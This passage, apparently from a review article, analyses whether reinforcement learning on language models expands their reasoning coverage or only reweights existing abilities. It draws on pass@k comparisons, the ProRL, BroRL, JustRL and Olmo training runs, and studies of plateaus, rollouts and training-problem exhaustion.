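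Chess differs from language in many ways; for example, these chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. But Shen and colleagues found the same relationships when they trained a billion-parameter language model on math, starting RL from checkpoints that had seen between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. In experiments with more than 100 language models trained from scratch, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that excessive pretraining and post-training both brought diminishing returns. Shen and colleagues think their own results help explain this. If pretraining loss determines much of the score after RL, then as additional pretraining lowers the loss by less, it should also raise that score by less.

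### Why dependence on pretraining doesn't settle the matter

The reweighting account predicts that better pretraining will lead to a higher plateau, because the model starts with more solutions for RL to reinforce. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this, finding that RL tends to amplify one style of output from the pretraining data until it dominates.

In Shen and colleagues' results, pretraining loss accounted for about 70% of the variation in puzzle scores before RL, but about 98% at the highest level of RL compute used in their formula. This fits the idea that pretraining gave the models abilities that often don't show up in a single attempt, and that RL then brought them out.

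Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theoretical reason why pretraining might matter in this way. They define a coverage profile, which isn't the same as coverage in the sense of pass@k. Take a reference source of good answers, and suppose that it gives a particular answer with probability q while the pretrained model gives it with probability p. The coverage profile at N is

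probability that q/p ≥ N

for an answer drawn from the reference. It measures how often the model makes a good answer at least N times too rare, so lower values are better. If the reference gives an answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 1,000. The model fails to cover that answer at N = 100, but covers it at N = 10,000.

The paper proves that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. It also proves that learning to predict the next token tends to improve the profile. This explains how ordinary pretraining could prepare a model to benefit from repeated sampling.

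But the proof covers only picking among answers that a fixed model has already written. RL changes the model as it goes, and what it learns on one problem can help on another. For methods such as GRPO, *The Coverage Principle* says only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary", citing Yue and colleagues. The theory therefore can't independently support Yue and colleagues' claim that the starting model limits what RL can achieve.

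The view that RL adds abilities predicts the same dependence on pretraining. If new skills grow out of simpler ones, a model with more reliable simple skills should learn more new skills. Fine-tuning on worked solutions shows a similar dependence. Yue and colleagues accept that copying a stronger model in this way can extend what a model can do, yet in Shen and colleagues' experiments, models with more pretraining also did consistently better after fine-tuning. A strong dependence on the starting model is therefore not enough to show that training adds nothing.

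Shen and colleagues also concluded that RL does more than sharpen a model's existing preferences among moves. They tested whether each move's probability after RL was its earlier probability raised to some fixed power, which would exaggerate all the model's preferences in the same way. In one 50-million-parameter model, the best-fitting power accounted for only 17% of the change. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had been unlikely and sometimes reinforced wrong ones.

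This counts against uniform sharpening, a narrower claim than the reweighting account. Reweighting by reward can raise an unlikely move above a likely one if the unlikely move wins. The promoted moves were also within the starting model's reach. Shen and colleagues count a correct move as a "tail discovery" if training raised it from below 5% probability into the model's top three. A move with a 4% probability has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

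Better evidence would come from starting models that differ in pass@k but not in pretraining loss. In the chess experiments, loss also accounted for 89% of the variation in pass@16 before RL, so those runs can't show whether the plateau tracks loss or pass@k. *The Coverage Principle* reports that, on a graph-reasoning task, continued training sometimes made a model better at predicting text but worse at covering good answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give checkpoints from before and after such a change the same RL training. If the reweighting account is right, the checkpoint with worse coverage should reach a lower plateau despite its better pretraining loss.

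## What happens when training continues for thousands of steps?

If plateaus often come from the recipe, changing the recipe partway through a long run should get a stalled model improving again. Researchers at NVIDIA tried this repeatedly on one small model. Other groups later continued from NVIDIA's checkpoints or trained the same starting model more simply, so we can compare several explanations for the stalls.

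### NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged training

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning from its much larger R1 model. The RL training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 H100 chips, equivalent to three weeks of continuous use.

The training set had about 136,000 problems in five categories: 40,000 in math, 37,000 in logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in coding and 10,000 in instruction following. Math and science answers received a reward of either 1 or 0. Answers in the other categories could receive partial rewards, such as the fraction of tests that a program passed.

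The team used GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model's answers varied. They raised the upper clipping threshold from the usual 0.2 to 0.4, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster. They also discarded problems whose 16 rollouts were all right or all wrong, and sampled at a high temperature of 1.2. At 0.6, both the average reward and the AIME score got worse early in training.

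The recipe kept a KL penalty, but its strength β was only 0.0001, too weak to limit the final success rate in practice. It could still slow improvement during training. According to *Scaling Up RL*, the penalty can come to dominate the training objective as the model moves away from its reference copy, which shrinks the useful updates.

The formula for estimating the penalty suggests how this could happen. For each token, it includes the reference copy's probability divided by the current model's. If training has made a token 100,000 times less likely but the model samples it anyway, that token alone adds about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 to the penalty, ten times the reward for a right answer.

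The team addressed this with a hard reset, which replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model and cleared the optimizer's running averages of earlier updates. The reset did not change the model's own weights.

### Eight runs in sequence

The team divided training into eight runs and changed something at the start of each new stage, often because scores had stalled or fallen.

| Run | Set-up or change | Result |
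|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four task families, without instruction following; limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same set-up | Scores rose again while answer length stayed fairly stable |
| 3 | Added instruction-following problems | Training continued until answers suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model repeated itself and didn't stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for answers that failed to end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, then gains began to level off |
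| 6 and 7 | 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16, with two hard resets | Scores and answer length rose again |
| 8 | Limit of about 16,000 tokens, back to 16 rollouts | Small gains on hard math such as AIME, larger gains elsewhere |

Compared with the starting model, the final model gained 14.7 percentage points on math (15.7 in another passage), 13.9 on coding, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 on science and 18.1 on instruction following.

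The puzzle figure exaggerates the improvement in reasoning. The starting model often put its answers in a box, as it did for math problems, instead of using the tags the puzzle prompts required, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. Training soon fixed the formatting, and the model then scored well on those easier puzzles. It often made little progress on harder kinds of puzzle, and the team attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

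The model's weights carried over from one run to the next, but the data, the reward, the number of rollouts and the length limit all changed along the way, often in response to problems. The eight runs therefore don't form a single learning curve like the one Khatri and colleagues fitted to their 7,400-step run, and a curve fitted through all of them would not predict the performance any one recipe would eventually reach.

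The second run gives the clearest evidence about limits. When the team extended the first run, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a hard reset with the same data and settings, validation scores improved again, so the first run's decline did not mean RL had improved the model as much as it could. The later recoveries are harder to interpret because each involved other changes.

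The team also decided when to intervene by watching a validation set that contained parts of its final benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and Codeforces. That could somewhat inflate the final scores on those tests, although the largest gains are too big for this to explain.

### The plateau at 3,000 steps

In August 2025, NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* extended training from 2,000 steps to 3,000. The new version cut the length limit back to about 8,000 tokens and switched a penalty for long answers on and off. It reset the reference copy every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if scores stalled, but no longer cleared the optimizer's averages. The model still improved, which suggests that clearing them isn't essential, though too much else changed for this to be a clean test.

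NVIDIA wrote that performance "continually improves with more RL training steps". Two months later, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) said the same 3,000-step checkpoint had plateaued, and in a later post NVIDIA wrote that the team "hit a wall". These accounts are compatible, because a model can improve steadily between steps 2,000 and 3,000 and then quickly stall.

BroRL tests whether more rollouts per problem can restart progress. It raises rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 and reduces problems per step from 512 to 128. Liu and colleagues continued training from the 3,000-step checkpoint with each setting, using 64 H100 chips. The table converts the training times into GPU-hours.

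| Training after step 3,000 | GPU-hours | Math | Coding | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 steps, 16 rollouts | 3,600 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 steps, 16 rollouts | 8,600 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 107 steps, 512 rollouts | 6,300 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 134 steps, 512 rollouts | 7,900 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 191 steps, 512 rollouts | 11,100 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

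Another 535 steps with 16 rollouts per problem added only a third of a point in math. The model gained 1.34 points in 191 steps with 512 rollouts per problem, though those steps used about 30% more GPU time and nearly twice as many rollouts in total. The larger setting was more efficient partly because the chips generated answers about twice as fast when producing hundreds for the same problem.

### The probability-mass argument

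Liu and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which training makes one choice among many tokens, some right and some wrong. In one update, the total probability of the right tokens, Q₊, changes by

(η/N) × [(R₊ − S)Q₋D₊ + (S − R₋)Q₊D₋ + S(Q₊U₋ − Q₋U₊)]

The subscript + stands for right and − for wrong. R₊ and R₋ are the rewards, η is the step size and N is the number of rollouts. D₊ and D₋ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the tokens the model drew, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the tokens it didn't draw. S is the sum of the drawn tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability.

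The first term in the bracket comes from making sampled correct tokens more likely, and the second from making sampled incorrect tokens less likely. Neither can reduce Q₊. The last term comes from unsampled tokens and can be negative. If S is positive, the update lowers the scores of all unsampled tokens, most of all those that were most likely. This can lower the scores of correct tokens more than those of incorrect ones.

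For example, suppose there are two correct tokens with probabilities of 30% and 60%, and one wrong token with 10%. Correct tokens earn 1 and the wrong one earns −1. If the model draws only the 30% token, the bracket equals −0.0018. The total probability of a correct token then falls, even though the token drawn was correct, because the update lowers the probability of the undrawn 60% token by more than it raises that of the 30% token. If the model draws all three, the bracket equals +0.0252 and the total probability rises.

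More rollouts make such omissions rarer. On average, a token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to the undrawn sums, where N is the number of draws. A token with a 1% probability is never drawn 85% of the time with 16 draws, but 0.6% of the time with 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, small samples sometimes made correct tokens less likely, while very large samples made every correct token more likely.

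The theorem covers a single small update and a single choice of token. A real answer contains thousands of tokens, and a problem may have so many right answers that most won't appear among 512 rollouts. Even in the simplified model, 512 draws miss a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about 95% of the time. The formula also allows S to be far from zero, but subtracting the average reward, as GRPO and ProRL do, tends to bring S closer to zero. So the harmful last part may be smaller in real training than in the example.

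The argument also describes pure reweighting, in which probability moves between choices the model already has. If the argument is right, it explains how a model can stall below its coverage ceiling, but it gives no reason to think more rollouts would add abilities.

### Was too little exploration the cause?

Liu and colleagues conclude that ProRL's plateau was caused by insufficient exploration and was not a fundamental limit. The renewed gains support the conclusion that the plateau was not fundamental, but they are much weaker evidence about what caused it.

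Nearly all the math improvement came from AIME 2024, an exam with only 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 49.6% to 57.5%. The average of the other five benchmarks barely changed, and scores on two of them fell slightly. Training with 16 rollouts also raised AIME 2024 accuracy, to 54.4%, so more than half the rise occurred without the larger number of rollouts.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods on more than 10,000 individual problem results after about 140 hours each. Mean pass@1 differed by 0.0033, or a third of a percentage point. With a standard error of about 0.0007, the difference was highly statistically significant. They argue that a small difference is to be expected after about 100 extra steps on a model already trained for 3,000.

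That standard error doesn't include the variation between training runs, because the test compares one run of each method. Khatri and colleagues used other models and tests, but their identical runs differed by more than 0.33 points, so a gap this small could easily come from chance.

A change in the length limit also complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues doubled the limit to about 16,000 tokens for "all subsequent training phases", but also say the comparison run used the original ProRL recipe, which had a limit of about 8,000. If only the 512-rollout run had the higher limit, we can't tell which change helped. If both runs had it, comparing them is fairer, but the gain over the 3,000-step checkpoint still combines the two changes. Longer answers probably don't explain the gain, since NVIDIA reports that BroRL used 745 fewer tokens on math tasks. But a higher limit could still have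 helped by letting the model finish more of its attempts during training.

BroRL also processed eight times as many useful rollouts per step and used a learning rate about 2.8 times as high. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, the plateau rose with batch size but hardly changed with the number of rollouts per problem, so BroRL's gains could come from its larger batch. A test with 512 rollouts per problem and 16 problems per step would keep the total rollouts per step at ProRL's level and isolate the effect of rollouts per problem.

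On some benchmarks, neither method produced consistent gains. Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for the harder problems. That's possible, but they tested only 16 and 512 on language models, so they have no evidence that a larger number would help.

### Had the useful problems run out?

A rival explanation is that the model had learned most of what it could from its training problems. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) tested the 3,000-step checkpoint on the ProRL training set and found that only about 25% of the problems still gave a learning signal, because the rollouts for each of the others were either all correct or all incorrect.

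Lu and colleagues made new problems from textbooks, a math forum and coding solutions. GPT-5 removed an important passage from each text and wrote plausible wrong alternatives, and the model had to pick the missing passage. About 70% of the new problems gave a useful signal. They then trained the checkpoint for another 1,100 H100 GPU-hours, with and without the new problems.

| Domain | Gain with the old problems | Gain with new problems added |
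|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.63 points | 2.71 points |
| Coding | 0.95 points | 2.12 points |
| Science | 0.13 points | 3.48 points |

The math score averages the same six benchmarks that BroRL uses, so the two gains are comparable. Training on new problems produced twice BroRL's gain with about a tenth of the compute, which is hard to explain if too few rollouts were the main obstacle.

Some of this gain could have come from new information, because the texts contained facts and methods that the model might not have known, and one of the options always contained a correct step. Improvement on such data therefore doesn't isolate what RL can get out of existing abilities.

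*RLVE* (2025) is less open to that objection because programs generate its problems, which include sorting lists, solving Sudokus and finding integrals. The problems come in 400 kinds and get harder as the model improves. Training the same 3,000-step checkpoint on them for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 GPU-hours on the old problems raised it by only 0.49.

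Smaller experiments in *RLVE* show how a training run can exhaust its useful problems. When a model practised sorting or multiplication within a fixed, easy range, the share of problems that gave a useful signal eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. Training on more kinds of problem improved accuracy on 50 kinds that the model had never practised. A single kind can supply endless problems, so variety mattered as well as quantity.

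This explanation overlaps with BroRL's. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 rollouts have a 1.6% chance of including a success, compared with 40% for 512 rollouts. A problem that looks useless with 16 rollouts can therefore be useful with 512. Liu and colleagues found that 62% of samples passed the filter for mixed results with 512 rollouts, compared with 41% with 16. More rollouts and new problems both give the model more to learn from, but new problems seem to have done this with far less compute here.

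A stronger model stopped improving much sooner. Lu and colleagues applied the ProRL recipe and data to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. Its average math score rose from 68.2% to 71.7% in 333 steps, then fell to 70.4% over the next 156. When they instead added the new problems at step 333, the score rose to 73.8% over the next 270 steps. How long a model keeps improving therefore depends partly on how well the problems suit it, so the number of steps is weak evidence about the model's own limits.

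### Other long runs

The same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model can also improve for thousands of steps without resets. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained it on math with one fixed set of settings, then applied the same recipe to another fine-tuned model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers extended its RL training after release. AIML-TUDA, a lab at TU Darmstadt, extended the RL training of the 7-billion-parameter version in *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*.

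| Run | Total RL steps | Compute | Change in scores | Had progress flattened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,380 | About 11,500 A800 GPU-hours | Nine math benchmarks: 37.7% to 54.9% | No plateau reported |
| JustRL from OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 3,440 | About 11,500 A800 GPU-hours | Nine math benchmarks: 56.7% to 64.3% | No plateau reported |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 2,300 | About 113,000 GPU-hours for the last 1,550 steps | AIME 2025: 72.5% at step 750, 78.1% at the end | Not fully |
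| Olmo 3.1 7B Think | 3,350 | Not stated | Last 1,850 steps: math 71.1% to 70.5%, instruction following 64.9% to 71.5% | Yes for math, but not for instruction following |

JustRL has no KL penalty, so it has no reference copy to reset. Its average of 54.9% is slightly higher than the 53.1% that He and colleagues measured for ProRL v2. Sustained improvement from this starting model therefore doesn't require resets, and ProRL's KL penalty may have caused some of its stalls. But the comparison is not controlled, because JustRL trained only on math while ProRL trained on five areas.

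JustRL also complicates the explanation that useful problems run out. It used only about 17,000 problems, so its longer run returned to each one roughly 66 times. Yet JustRL reports steady improvement with no long plateau. The average training reward was only about 0.4 at the end. If right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, that corresponds to about 70% accuracy, which left many problems to learn from.

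JustRL's score on AIME 2024 rises from 28% to 58% on He and colleagues' training curve, but from 29.9% to 52.6% in their final results. They haven't tested whether the training recipe keeps working beyond these runs.

Small changes to the JustRL recipe made its accuracy level off. With a penalty for overlong answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 plateaued at about 50%, compared with 55% for the unchanged recipe at a similar stage. Adding a more lenient answer checker to the penalty lowered it to 45%. The curves separated only after about 2,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the difference. Entropy was much lower in both altered runs, at 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 1.2 to 1.4, which suggests the model stopped exploring too early.

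The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model shows that a slow start to RL can be followed by larger gains. Before RL, developers had fine-tuned it on worked reasoning and on pairs of better and worse answers. The first 750 RL steps raised AIME 2025 accuracy by only 1.8 points, but the next 1,550 added 5.6. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the gains were 13.2 and then 20.5 points. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers stopped because of limited compute.

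However, the extra steps barely changed the model's LiveCodeBench score and lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, by about 5 points. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 10.5 points on chat, while its math and coding scores stayed flat or fell slightly. A single run can therefore keep improving in one area after it has stopped improving in another.

The Darmstadt lab also trained a version with logic problems added to the same training data. According to *OlmoLogic 7B Think*, this model gained 5.4 points on logic tests it hadn't trained on and 1.9 on math. The version trained only on the original data gained nothing on logic and lost 0.5 points on math over the same number of steps. With only one run of each, the difference in math could be partly noise, but the result again suggests that the choice of training problems had kept scores flat.

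## Does longer training bring new problems within reach?

The direct test of a coverage ceiling is to compare the coverage of the starting model and the trained model at the same large number of attempts. In most published comparisons, the trained model solves a few problems that the starting model never solved, but fails on a larger number that the starting model could solve.

### Where the pass@k curves cross

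Yue and colleagues ran this test on math, coding and visual reasoning, mostly with models that other groups had trained. The math runs started from pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, mainly Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The coding and visual runs started from fine-tuned models. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, and on most benchmarks they got either 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem.

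The trained models led at one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The two trained models with the strongest AIME 2024 scores also eventually fell behind their starting models, after beginning nearly 30 points ahead.

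Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, only one of which was new.

The metric can detect wider coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning from its larger R1 model, scored well above its starting model across the whole range of k.

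Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's answers. These answers were about as likely as the starting model's own more typical ones, which they take as evidence that the reasoning was already in the starting model. But they checked only two problems, and their measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in an answer. In a 1,000-token answer, one decisive step with a probability of 1 in a million would raise perplexity by only about 1.4%, so the check could easily miss a new idea that took only a few tokens to state.

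### How far below the ceiling the runs stayed

For a controlled comparison, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

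After 450 steps, pass@1 on the test problems was still 41 points below the starting model's pass@256. In a comparison of six algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, the gap ranged from 41 to 45 points.

The coverage ceiling therefore can't have slowed these runs. Test accuracy rose by 1.2 points in the last 150 steps, and at that rate it would take about 5,000 more steps to reach the ceiling. When accuracy is this far below the ceiling, neither continued improvement nor a slowdown tests the reweighting account.

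The drop in pass@256 is a separate finding, and it may be partly due to the small training set. With 128 problems per step, the model went through all 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so a lot of the later learning was specific to the training problems. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

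Yue and colleagues tried several changes to the set-up. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 slightly improved coverage, but the starting model still had higher coverage at large k. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers had as much entropy as the starting model's. That helped a little, so lost variety explains only part of the deficit.

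### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, particularly on AIME. If the starting model guesses more widely than the trained one, its lead at large k may have little to do with reasoning.

Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On grade-school math, each model had 25 such problems. The starting model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23 of its own. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the starting model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the starting model produced a sound solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six. At least in this small sample, the starting model's rare successes did not come mainly from guessing.

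*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion by checking far more solutions. Its metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the pass@k formula but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are right. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times, and the paper reports separate results for accepting a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts are favourable.

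Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the starting model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead under CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, which the starting model could already solve in a few tries, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. They suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike the training data, which contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

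The result depends on the judge. Accepting bad reasoning would tend to help the starting model at large k, so it couldn't easily create the trained model's lead. Rejecting good reasoning is a bigger concern. The judge required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so it might have marked down the starting model's much shorter answers even when they were valid. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues measured average lengths of about 1,200 tokens for the starting model and 6,900 for the trained one. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand and agreed with the judge's rejections, which reduces this concern.

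Wen and colleagues' theorem explains how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning leads to it 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Solutions with correct reasoning average 0.9, so GRPO makes them more likely, while flawed ones average 0.1 and become less likely. This is still reweighting, because it strengthens correct reasoning that the model already produces. The theorem also requires correct reasoning to be more likely than flawed reasoning to lead to a right answer, and they acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when this fails. In their training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

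### Problems gained and problems lost

Total coverage can hide changes in which problems a model solves. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues therefore sort problems by whether the starting model and the trained model solve them at least once. The four categories are preservation (both do), expansion (only the trained model does), shrinkage (only the starting model does) and out of support (neither does). They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on math problems and 1,024 or 2,048 on other problems, including coding, science and factual questions.

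| Trained model | Preservation | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

All six runs began from models that developers had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and in all six the losses outnumber the gains.

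The two ProRL models are the most relevant to longer training because v2 continued training for about 1,000 more steps. Compared with the starting model, v2 gained 12 more problems than v1 and lost 12 more. Both versions solved 2,436 problems in total, fewer than the starting model's 2,563, so the extra training changed which problems the model could solve but not how many. NVIDIA also changed parts of the recipe between the versions, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

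Raw counts exaggerate the imbalance between losses and gains, because the starting model solved 2,563 problems and failed only 841. ProRL v2 lost 6.8% of the problems the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had failed. On the math benchmarks, the starting model left only 136 problems unsolved. V2 solved nine of them, or 6.6%, and lost 4.4% of the math problems the starting model had solved. These benchmarks therefore offer few chances to observe new abilities, and the starting model had failed each of those 136 problems thousands of times.

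Chance also moves problems between categories. Suppose both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average. If each gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it, which counts as a gain, and an equal chance that only the starting model does, which counts as a loss. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could explain some of the 48. To get a baseline, one could sample the starting model a second time and count how many problems it gained and lost compared with the first round.

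The same caution applies to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, though losses elsewhere increasingly offset these gains. The paper concludes that training acquired reasoning capacity for problems the starting model couldn't solve at all. But a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts without any training.

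Two groups report conflicting results for the same models on coding problems. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had clearly higher pass@k than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1 also led consistently on the one version they tested it on. Wu and colleagues allowed 2,048 attempts and found almost no difference for AceReason, which trailed the starting model by 62.5% to 62.8% on one version and 63.4% to 64.1% on another. Skywork-OR1 was also slightly behind. The starting model may have caught up with the extra attempts, or the two groups' evaluation settings may explain the disagreement.

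### Coverage during a single run

Most of the runs that Yue and colleagues tested may have been too short. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL's developers suggested that earlier experiments had ended before real exploration could begin. If so, coverage should start to recover as training continues.

To see whether coverage would recover, Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps, with 256 attempts per problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, coverage instead fell from 88.0% to 86.5% in the first 120 steps and to 79.7% by step 300. At step 30, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained only five and lost 61, so some of the early gains had disappeared.

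Coverage finished lower on five of the six benchmarks and unchanged on the sixth. On Minerva and AIME 2025, it briefly rose above the starting level before falling back, so a study that ended during the rise would have reported an expansion.

Three hundred steps is a short run, and ProRL trained the same starting model for much longer with a much smaller loss of coverage. Its first version solved 89.3% of the OlympiadBench problems, compared with 92.7% for the starting model. Wu and colleagues used 8,192 attempts for that comparison, which makes rare successes easier to find, so this decline isn't directly comparable with the one in the DAPO run. The ProRL result still suggests that coverage doesn't have to keep falling at the DAPO run's pace, but it doesn't show that 2,000 steps were enough to turn the loss into a gain.

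### Puzzles where the trained model stays ahead

The best evidence of wider coverage comes from three kinds of logic puzzles, on which ProRL v1 kept its lead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. In graph coloring, the model must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In one-dimensional ARC, it must infer a rule that transforms a row of digits, and in BoxNet, it must plan how to move boxes to their targets.

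| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| One-dimensional ARC | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| BoxNet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |

On graph coloring, ProRL meets the demanding standard of exceeding the starting model's coverage ceiling in a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 88%, while the starting model's pass@256 is 29% and its pass@2,048 is 76%. Because the starting model's coverage rises so much between 256 and 2,048 attempts, a ceiling measured at 256 would have been far too low for this puzzle.

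However, the starting model reached 90% with 4,096 attempts. It could already solve most of these puzzles occasionally, and reweighting can explain how training made those successes common. The starting model also solved an easier set of coloring puzzles 14% of the time in one attempt. ProRL's training data included puzzles from the same collection, so practice on easier ones could have made the harder ones solvable.

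More sampling seems less likely to erase ProRL's lead on BoxNet, which grew from 7 points at one attempt to 11 at 1,024 and 15 at 16,384. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2026) reports a sharper contrast on visual mazes, where the trained model succeeded but the starting model stayed at 0% as the number of attempts increased.

Formatting can exaggerate gains like these. The starting model often wrote BoxNet plans and ARC answers in a format the checker rejected, while ProRL had learned the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more lenient before comparing the models. They still list better formatting as a possible cause of the remaining gains, along with better coordination of steps the starting model could already do separately.

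*Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows that most of an apparent expansion in math coverage came from training the model to reason under a prompt that had previously discouraged it. RL seemed to widen coverage considerably when the model answered with its thinking mode off. With thinking mode on both before and after 100 steps of RL, pass@1 rose by 7.2 points, but pass@256 on the harder problems stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value.

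On other puzzles, the trained model barely benefited from extra attempts. ProRL solved 28% of the leg-counting puzzles in one attempt, 30% in two and 30% in 1,024. Between one attempt and 1,024, the starting model rose from 4% to 40%. On puzzles about family relationships, the starting model rose from 14% to 100%, while ProRL rose from 84% to 88%. Some of the starting model's success on the family puzzles must come from guessing, since there are few words for relatives and 1,024 guesses will cover most of them. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time loses coverage on such a test even if its reasoning hasn't become worse.

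Wu and colleagues measured this concentration on math benchmarks. ProRL's final answers were much less varied than the starting model's (their entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66), even though its token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. So keeping token-level entropy high, as many long-run recipes try to do, doesn't guarantee that a model will keep producing different answers.

### Mixed results from one training set

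Cheng and colleagues found both wider and narrower coverage after training on the same math problems. They took 1,024 samples per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base and from its two RL-trained versions at step 200.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, start | Pass@1, math RL | Pass@1,024, start | Pass@1,024, math RL | Pass@1,024, math and code RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
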